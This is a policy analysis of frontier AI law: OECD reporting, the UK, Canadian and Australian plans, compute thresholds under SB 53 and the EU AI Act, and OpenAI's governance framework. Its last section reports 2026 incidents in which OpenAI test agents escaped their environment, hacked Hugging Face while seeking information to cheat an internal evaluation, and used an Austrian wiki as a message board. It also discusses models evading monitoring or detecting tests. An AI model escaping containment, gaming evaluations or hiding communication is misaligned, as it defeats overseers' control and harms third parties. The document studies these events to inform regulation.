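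Because all participants answer the same questions, their reports are easier to compare than frameworks that each company organizes differently. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and companies can describe their practices in general terms or not take part. A large developer can draw most of its answers from documents it already prepares for California and the EU. The framework is more useful for companies below those laws' thresholds, including several Japanese technology firms that reported in the first round, because their OECD reports may be their only public accounts of how they manage AI risk.

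The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, so it can create binding law, but only for the states that join it. The Council is a human rights organization separate from the EU. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU and 18 countries had signed the convention, but none had ratified it as of March 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members.

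Ratification would not by itself give OpenAI or Google a new duty. The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each state may apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through other measures, which could include an existing law such as the EU AI Act. The treaty is also technology-neutral and has no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities to test for.

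Other international texts have even less legal force. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI address governments and are not legally binding, although 193 countries support UNESCO's.

### The UK and the Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. It relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its US counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. British officials can learn a great deal from these tests, but companies can legally refuse access.

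The institute can offer companies expertise they may lack, which gives them a reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. That expertise is becoming more important. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. An institute that depends on goodwill may find it hard to insist on the longer tests and deeper access this problem requires.

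The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". This would set international principles on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

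California's law and the EU's Code together already cover disclosure and independent checks. The compact could still matter if G20 governments that lack such rules put them into national law. Until they did, the compact would not bind developers.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an institution rather than a set of principles. In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that AI Minister Evan Solomon discussed such an organization with foreign counterparts.

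The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on standards for banks and markets. It has no legal power over banks, but its members agree to apply the standards at home and to let other members review how well they do so. A technology board built this way could reduce the duplication developers now face, for instance by agreeing on one form for incident reports. National regulators would still need to enforce what it agreed.

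The plan has some support in Europe. In their November open letter, three policy groups asked EU leaders to back the board, Uuk reports. The European Commission is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. But the board did not yet exist on December 3, when Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

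### Australia's planned duties

Australia's plan comes closest to adding a real safety duty outside the US and the EU. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on November 10, 2026, that the government would legislate for all frontier AI companies operating in the country and create a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks among the requirements.

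The announcement followed a review of how Australia had handled an OpenAI model's unauthorized access to a government health data portal. It recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report "misaligned behavior" as well as cyber incidents, and consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Xinhua reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations.

Much of this would duplicate existing law. Companies that sign the EU's Code normally need outside evaluators already, and the US state laws require published frameworks. Two parts could go further. Compulsory independent evaluation would apply even to a company such as Meta, which in the EU can now try to show that its own testing is adequate. A duty to report misaligned behavior could cover cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions but causes too little harm or risk to count as a critical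 safety incident in California.

Whether it does either depends on a bill that the Australian government has not yet introduced. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has set no date for introducing it. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, but has not yet said how it will decide which models qualify.

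## Which models the laws cover: the compute thresholds

The EU and the US states mainly use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, but they set different thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those models fall below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so those states' safety duties don't apply to them.

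### A presumption in Europe and a fixed line in the states

| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk | The model is a frontier model |
| Individual exceptions | Officials can exempt a model or add a smaller one | None |
| Company size | No revenue test | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |

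The EU AI Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations counts as evidence that it does, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The AI Office can exempt such a model, and can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, according to a summary of the frontier laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Act lets officials consider benchmark results, the size of the model and how many businesses use it. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at about 10^23 operations, according to CSIS.

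In the three states, the compute threshold alone determines which models the law covers. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not covered even if it outperforms every model that is, and no state official can add it. California's lawmakers chose this deliberately. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the late amendments to SB 53.

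A revenue test then determines which companies above the compute threshold count as large frontier developers. The committee first proposed it in July 2025 to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". A start-up that has trained a frontier model becomes a large frontier developer in 2027 if its 2026 revenue passes $500 million. Revenue from any business counts, including affiliates' revenue, so a retailer already above $500 million would qualify as soon as it trained a frontier model.

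### What counts toward the total

Under the statutory wording reproduced by the California Department of Technology, the compute total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behaviors that worked.

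Later training counts toward the threshold, so a model can cross it after release. A developer that keeps training the same base model and sells a new version every few months must add the compute from each round to the total. The law might cover version 3 even if it didn't cover version 1 and neither update was large.

A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A hospital software firm that downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it on medical records therefore does not become one. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses roughly a third or more of the original training compute.

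The state definition counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for their precision, though chips can do less precise arithmetic faster. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, puts the usual gain from 8-bit over 16-bit arithmetic at about two to one. A run that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the state threshold, could therefore use 1.6 × 10^26 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is above it, on the same chips in the same number of weeks.

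It is less clear how to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which one model produces to train another. A recital in the EU Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes this compute. California's definition doesn't mention it. A developer could argue that compute a large model used to generate training data counts toward the large model's total, or toward neither model's total.

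### A worked example

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustments. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula includes only those.

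Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 operations

That is more than five times the EU threshold and just over half the state threshold. If the developer sells the model in both the EU and these states, it must evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks under EU law, but the states' duties for individual models don't apply.

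The developer then adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.04 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states, even if its name and number of parameters stay the same.

Whether the model crosses the threshold could depend on how the developer counts the reinforcement learning. Suppose the model generates 21 trillion tokens of practice answers and is then trained on all of them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, which together come to roughly 5 × 10^25 operations. If the developer counted only the training, the reinforcement learning would come to 3.8 × 10^25 and the model's total to 9.2 × 10^25, below the threshold. The statute's reference to computing "for" reinforcement learning seems to include generating the answers, since the method can't work without them, but no court has ruled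 on this.

The date of coverage also depends on the developer's plans, because California's definition counts computing that a developer intends to use. If the developer planned both stages from the outset, it became a frontier developer when the first stage began, but it became one later if it decided on the extra training afterwards.

### Duties on the company and duties on each model

The state laws cover a company once it trains one frontier model, but most of what it must then tell the state or the public concerns only its frontier models.

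| Duties that follow from the company's status | Duties that follow from a particular frontier model |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Publish a transparency report at release |
| File a disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | Report critical safety incidents |
| Hire an auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Summarize risks from internal use |
| Run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | |

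The framework itself straddles the two columns, because SB 53 requires it to apply only to the developer's frontier models.

A company's status also does not expire under the definition, because it covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. A developer that trained one in 2025 and only smaller models since would still be a frontier developer. It would have a framework but perhaps no new model to report on.

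A large developer might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and use it only in-house. It might then train a smaller model on the large one's answers (a technique called distillation), using 4 × 10^25 operations, and sell the smaller model worldwide. California would receive summaries of any assessment of the risks from the large model's internal use. The developer wouldn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the large model and the small one isn't a frontier model. Yet the small model may have inherited much of what made the large one dangerous. New York's first bill would have covered the small model. EU law covers it without a special rule on distillation, because the EU's threshold is lower and 4 × 10^25 operations exceeds it.

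### How many models cross each line

According to CSIS's reading of data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI training runs, three models had crossed 10^26 operations by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. On those figures, the EU's full duties could cover about eighteen models, and the states' model duties could cover the three above 10^26.

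The counts are estimates, and they predate the models released since the summer. Developers rarely publish parameter or token numbers, so outsiders estimate them from prices, chips and speed. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the guess after reading Kaplan's article. An error of that size is enough to move a model across the state threshold.

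Kaplan's figures are better evidence for Claude than Epoch's because they come from the company that trained the models. They also count compute in roughly the same way as the statute. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that they include training after the first stage, such as reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote that in many cases the models used "considerably less" compute than the threshold.

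Anthropic can still fall under the state laws, because a single model above 10^26 is enough to make it a frontier developer. "Most" allows for some models above that threshold, and Nesov thinks the company's largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, are probably among them. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered, although CSIS inferred from the Epoch data that only xAI and OpenAI would be.

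The larger effect is that the states learn less about models below their threshold. If a Claude model below it deceived Anthropic to escape monitoring, the company would have no duty to report it in California, or in New York or Illinois after January 1, so the 72-hour deadline would never start. The EU's duty to report serious incidents could still apply if the model had crossed the 10^25 threshold and the deception had caused one of the listed harms. For models between the two thresholds, the EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires a risk assessment.

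### Reports on models below the state line

Some developers publish safety reports whether or not a statute requires them. Anthropic released a system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, in October 2025, before any state frontier law was in force. In it, the company explained which level of safeguards it had chosen under its own safety policy. So a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may well come with the same kind of document as one above that threshold.

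Companies have a fairly strong incentive to keep doing this. A signatory of the EU's Code must write a model report for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations that it sells in the Union, so publishing part of that report takes little extra work. Customers also compare system cards. And a company that published reports only for some models would reveal which ones it considered to be above the threshold.

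But a developer that reports voluntarily can omit whatever it likes or stop publishing. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also weaker for smaller models, because the act ties that risk to frontier models. A company could bring its smaller models back under the law by writing a framework that promises to assess all its models. If it then skipped an assessment, California's attorney general could argue that it had failed to follow its framework. The company would reply that the act requires a framework only for frontier models and that the rest is voluntary. That defense would be weaker if the company had also claimed to follow the framework in full, since the act separately bans misleading statements about compliance.

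### Cheaper training and larger training runs

A compute threshold works as long as dangerous capabilities need a lot of computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The same capability, no less dangerous, would drop below the state line almost immediately and below the EU line after about 15 months.

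Developers can also use the compute they save to improve their largest models, which keeps the best ones above the threshold for longer. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could match it with a third of that. An equally capable model would then sit right at the state threshold, while a clearly better one would still need more compute. On this view, the fixed threshold stops covering the second-best models first. But Kaplan has said that some models trained with less than 10^26 operations had pushed the frontier forward, which suggests that the threshold already misses some frontier models.

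As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed the compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

Given these trends, the threshold would have to rise to keep the law focused on the few largest developers, but fall to keep up with gains in efficiency. Kumar and Manning also modeled a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload stable. But models would no longer be covered once a competitor had trained something big enough, and a developer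 could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing its rivals' undisclosed training compute.

The compute threshold has also become a political dispute in Washington. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that sets it at 10^25. He said Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he repeated the criticism on November 30 and put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the bill's threshold. Kaplan's article, published four days later, undercuts that comparison, at least for Anthropic, because a threshold of 10^26 would already miss most of the company's 2026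 releases. Sacks's concern about start-ups is a better argument, but a revenue test like the states' can address it without a higher compute threshold.

### Testing for capability

The most direct fix would be to cover models based on what they can do. For example, a law could apply to any model that helps a novice make a pathogen, however little compute was used to build it.

But someone has to run the test before anyone knows whether the law applies. The developer would usually do it, and would have a reason to test less rigorously. Compute is a cruder measure, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using evaluations to determine which safeguards they need. It also recommends that regulators update the compute threshold and add other measures as the technology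 changes.

The EU system already works roughly this way. A staged system like this still misses dangerous models that fall below the first threshold, so that threshold has to be low enough to catch them, but lowering it means more paperwork for harmless models.

### Letting officials designate models

Designation lets officials cover models that fall below the compute threshold. The AI Office could designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations if its capabilities warranted it. CSIS suggests that Michigan's lawmakers consider something similar for models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew attention in January 2025 for its reported training cost of about $6 million.

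An abandoned draft of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the Legislature if developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could have proposed a remedy but could not have extended the law to those developers without a new statute. Governor Newsom had raised the same concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones that bill covered. The version of SB 53 he later signed uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and includes no power to consider models below it.

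Designation is less predictable for developers and tends to come late, because officials must first notice the model. If its weights are free to download by then, imposing new duties on the developer won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A third approach, entity-based regulation, would apply safety duties to a company based on its size or AI spending, and cover everything it builds. The developer in the distillation example would then have to report on the small model too. Regulators could check spending and revenue against audited accounts, which is easier than reconstructing a training run.

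Michigan's bill, H.B. 4668, goes partway. By CSIS's account, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for models over the previous 12 months. A proposed California ballot measure went further. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the text submitted for that measure, measures a company's scale by:

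- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training compute above 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees working on AI

To be covered, a company would have had to meet the size requirement, do substantial AI research and development in California, and control systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

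Company-based rules can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. A team of 30 people with little revenue could distill such a model from the outputs of a larger company's model and stay below every size threshold. The rules would also require a large company to report on models that pose very little danger, unless the law allowed a shorter report for those.

The state laws could borrow from this approach and keep their threshold, since they already identify companies by compute and revenue. They could require the transparency report for every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases above, say, 10^25 operations. This would not change the number of regulated companies or add duties for small developers, and signatories of the EU's Code would already have done most of the work. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the present tests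 for their clear, narrow scope, though even it says the definition of a frontier model could be improved.

California's Department of Technology must consider such changes soon, when it reviews the statute's definitions. The statute requires the department to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and easy to apply before training, but hard for outsiders to verify. The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's article.

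In November, the governor recommended baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", which may supersede that review. If lawmakers took those words literally, the 10^26 threshold would no longer determine which companies must meet California's basic safety standards.

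## OpenAI's single framework for California and the EU

A developer whose model falls under both SB 53 and the EU AI Act has to describe its safety practices to two governments. OpenAI does much of this in one document, which it released on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The document offers a way to test the Brussels effect. If strict European rules spread through company practice, some should appear among the promises OpenAI has to keep in California.

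### One document with two legal roles

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names both laws. It serves as the company's frontier AI framework in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of the fuller safety and security framework that goes to the AI Office.

The framework's four risk categories match the Code's list: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. SB 53 has no manipulation category. OpenAI placed California's remaining categories under the European headings. For example, its description of loss of control includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, an item taken almost directly from SB 53.

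OpenAI also uses "systemic" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, and applies the framework to any model that either law covers. The framework therefore covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and sold in the EU, although that is too little compute to make it a frontier model in California.

But OpenAI doesn't make every European promise in full, or make it everywhere.

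| What the Code asks of signatories | What OpenAI's public document promises | Limited to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess manipulation and define measurable risk tiers for it | Names the risk but sets no tiers | No |
| Hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable | Not to deploy the model unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough | No |
| Normally use independent outside evaluators | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | No |
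| Normally update the model report every six months | Decide every six months whether an update is necessary | Yes |
| Record failures to follow the framework | Draw up a plan to correct them | Yes |

The last two rows show how easily a company can make different commitments in different jurisdictions within a single document. OpenAI added a few words limiting these promises to the EU, so the promises create no duty in California. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code.

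This document makes only a weak promise on outside evaluators, so it does not extend one of the Code's most demanding rules to California. OpenAI may still be following the Code, because its confidential framework may be stricter.

### How an EU rule could become enforceable in California

Manipulation is the clearest example of a European requirement in OpenAI's California framework. It could become enforceable there in four steps:

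1. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.
2. OpenAI, a signatory, lists manipulation among the risks that its framework addresses.
3. OpenAI designates that document as its frontier AI framework under SB 53.
4. Breaking that framework violates SB 53.

If OpenAI then released a model without considering manipulation at all, California could try to penalize it for skipping an assessment that no California law requires.

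OpenAI's best defense would be that SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk, which leaves out manipulation. OpenAI's document supports this defense, since its stated role in California is to cover "catastrophic risks, as defined under the TFAIA" (the initials of SB 53's formal title). On that reading, the manipulation passage belongs only to the EU summary, which is in the same document.

The attorney general could answer that the penalty clause covers the whole framework. METR describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding without limiting this to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also marked some promises as applying only in the EU but left the manipulation passage unmarked, so a court might infer that OpenAI meant it to apply in both places. OpenAI probably still has the better argument, because a law about mass casualties is an odd basis for a fine over election interference.

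The attorney general would also struggle to show what OpenAI had failed to do, because OpenAI promises so little about manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI could also delete the passage if it published its reasons, although its duty under the Code would continue.

California has a better chance of enforcing promises about dangers that appear on both lists. None of the three US state laws contains the Code's rule on holding back dangerous models, but OpenAI has written a similar rule into its framework. Suppose OpenAI finds that a model could help novices create a known pathogen and judges its own safeguards inadequate. If it released the model anyway, California could sue over the broken promise, and OpenAI couldn't argue that biological weapons fall outside SB 53.

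Cyber offense is a closer case. California's definition covers attacks that a model carries out largely on its own, while OpenAI's second cyber tier also includes models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The state would have to argue that a promise about models that help human hackers also concerns catastrophic risk.

From January 1, New York's law may require OpenAI to say when it uses outside evaluators and what they do, because a statement that it "may" consult them hardly describes its practice "in detail".

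### The dispute over missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, has accused OpenAI of breaking this framework. In a September 2026 analysis, the group alleged at least three violations of SB 53 that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The framework divides cyber risks, risks from biological and similar weapons, and loss-of-control risks into three tiers. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

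OpenAI had assessed these models under its own older policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company told Fortune it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

This answer works fairly well for cyber risk. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" because the model, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This capability is very close to the Frontier Governance Framework's definition of Tier 3, so a reader can work out the missing tier.

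Using one framework works less well for loss of control, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such category, as the Midas Project points out. OpenAI did publish relevant tests. According to its system card, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the company's Sol model.

These tests measure how often a model misbehaves, while the loss-of-control tiers depend largely on what it is capable of. A Tier 2 model, for example, can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A model could have that ability and rarely use it, so readers can't infer its tier from a low rate of misbehavior.

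Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what exactly it promised. Forlini says OpenAI committed to assigning every new model a tier in each category, but the framework's wording is looser. OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", sets none for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier.

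The attorney general could also rely on SB 53's separate rule on transparency reports, which must summarize a company's risk assessments under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier but left the tier out of the report, the report may be incomplete. If OpenAI never assessed the risk, it may have failed to follow its framework. The company could avoid both problems by showing that its published alignment tests were the assessment, or that assigning a tier wasn't practicable.

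The loss-of-control allegation is therefore the most serious, but the attorney general would also have to show that each model exceeded California's compute threshold.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that, under the Preparedness Framework, the model's "High" cyber rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but called its wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the rule required extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came with the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

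No authority appears to have ruled on either complaint by early December 2026. California made a related allegation in November, when it sued OpenAI over AI agents that hacked another company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

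Those older laws may give the state more leverage. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. That could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53.

### How other companies arrange their documents

OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate, voluntary document, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. California may be unable to enforce promises that appear only in that document, because they are not clearly part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

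The two documents aren't fully separate. OpenAI states that together they describe its practices, and the newer one cites an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI approves models for release. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project also relies on the Preparedness Framework. If assessments under that policy count as compliance with SB 53, the attorney general could argue that breaking the policy violates the law.

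Anthropic also separates its legal and voluntary commitments. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The announcement of the framework listed the risks of cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not manipulation. Anthropic has signed the EU's Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the AI Office whether or not its California framework mentions that risk.

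Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and these differed on manipulation:

- **Google DeepMind** added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The timing suggests European influence, but the company had already been researching manipulation.
- **xAI** organized its August 2025 framework around malicious use and loss of control. It signed the Code's safety chapter, so it must assess manipulation as well.
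- **Meta** dealt with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological risks in its February 2025 framework. It hasn't signed the Code, so it has no commitment to follow the Code's risk list.

In November 2025, METR labeled which parts of a sample framework came from SB 53 and which were relevant to the Code. A developer could use such labels in a single document that meets both sets of rules, to show which promises it intends California to enforce. OpenAI's document has few of these labels, so the legal status of its manipulation passage is uncertain.

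### Shared origins or a Brussels effect

Companies and lawmakers had been borrowing from one another for years, so the overlap between California's rules, the Code and OpenAI's framework doesn't show that Europe set the standard. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compared several companies' published frameworks with the Code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment. The study predates SB 53's entry into force and OpenAI's new framework, so it records what companies had already chosen to publish.

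CSIS argues that the rules and company practice evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the Code's transparency group and coauthored the report that led to SB 53. Many of the same civil society groups worked on both the California and EU rules, some with the same philanthropic funders. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so lawmakers on both continents heard from largely the same firms.

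CSIS's account fits most of OpenAI's framework. Lawmakers and companies in both California and the EU were already concerned about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI had also promised to hold back dangerous models when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, a year before the EU published its Code, so Europe will deserve only part of the credit if California enforces that promise.

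Shared origins explain OpenAI's coverage of manipulation less well. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and no US state frontier law requires companies to assess it. OpenAI then included the risk in a document it wrote partly to satisfy the Code. This is good evidence of a Brussels effect, but the effect is weak because OpenAI has not yet set a threshold or promised a specific test for manipulation.

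OpenAI is also trying to influence the next set of rules. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published six days after its framework, proposes a federal system based on the "emerging consensus" in state safety laws. OpenAI described its August call for a stronger SB 53 as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", according to Fortune (2026). A company that already follows a rule gives up little when it becomes law, while competitors that don't have to catch up.

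## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents under California and EU reporting rules

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In September it confirmed that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The wiki case led to an official incident report in Europe. California said the far more serious break-in fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53.

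### What the agents did

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's later complaint. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

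Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The complaint alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

The wiki belongs to a site in Graz. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used it. Six days later, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face announcement, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

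### SB 53's definitions and the Hugging Face break-in

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the break-in did not meet the threshold. The text of SB 53 in AGORA largely supports that view, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines require an injury or a disaster.

**Access to model weights.** A developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. There is no sign that the agents' attack on Hugging Face's systems hurt anyone. Hugging Face stores other developers' model weights, but OpenAI has to report only incidents that concern its own frontier models.

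**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the act's list of dangers, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. However, the harm was far below the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Damage to data could count because "property" includes intangible property, but nothing suggests that Hugging Face lost close to $1 billion.

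The act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible loss, so the more natural reading is that the risk materializes only when a loss of that size occurs. The attorney general could still argue that a smaller loss is enough, because the clause requires only "harm" once the risk has materialized. The risk would then have materialized when the agents attacked a company with nobody supervising them.

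**Loss of control.** OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but the act's loss-of-control clause applies only if that causes death or bodily injury. An escaped model could delete a company's databases without triggering the clause.

The last definition covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It is the only definition that could plausibly have applied, because it doesn't require injury.

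### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

To come under the deception clause, an event has to meet four conditions:

- The model is a frontier model, so its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- The way it does so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

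Outsiders can't easily check the first condition. It doesn't matter that the models were unreleased, since SB 53's incident reports also cover internal use.

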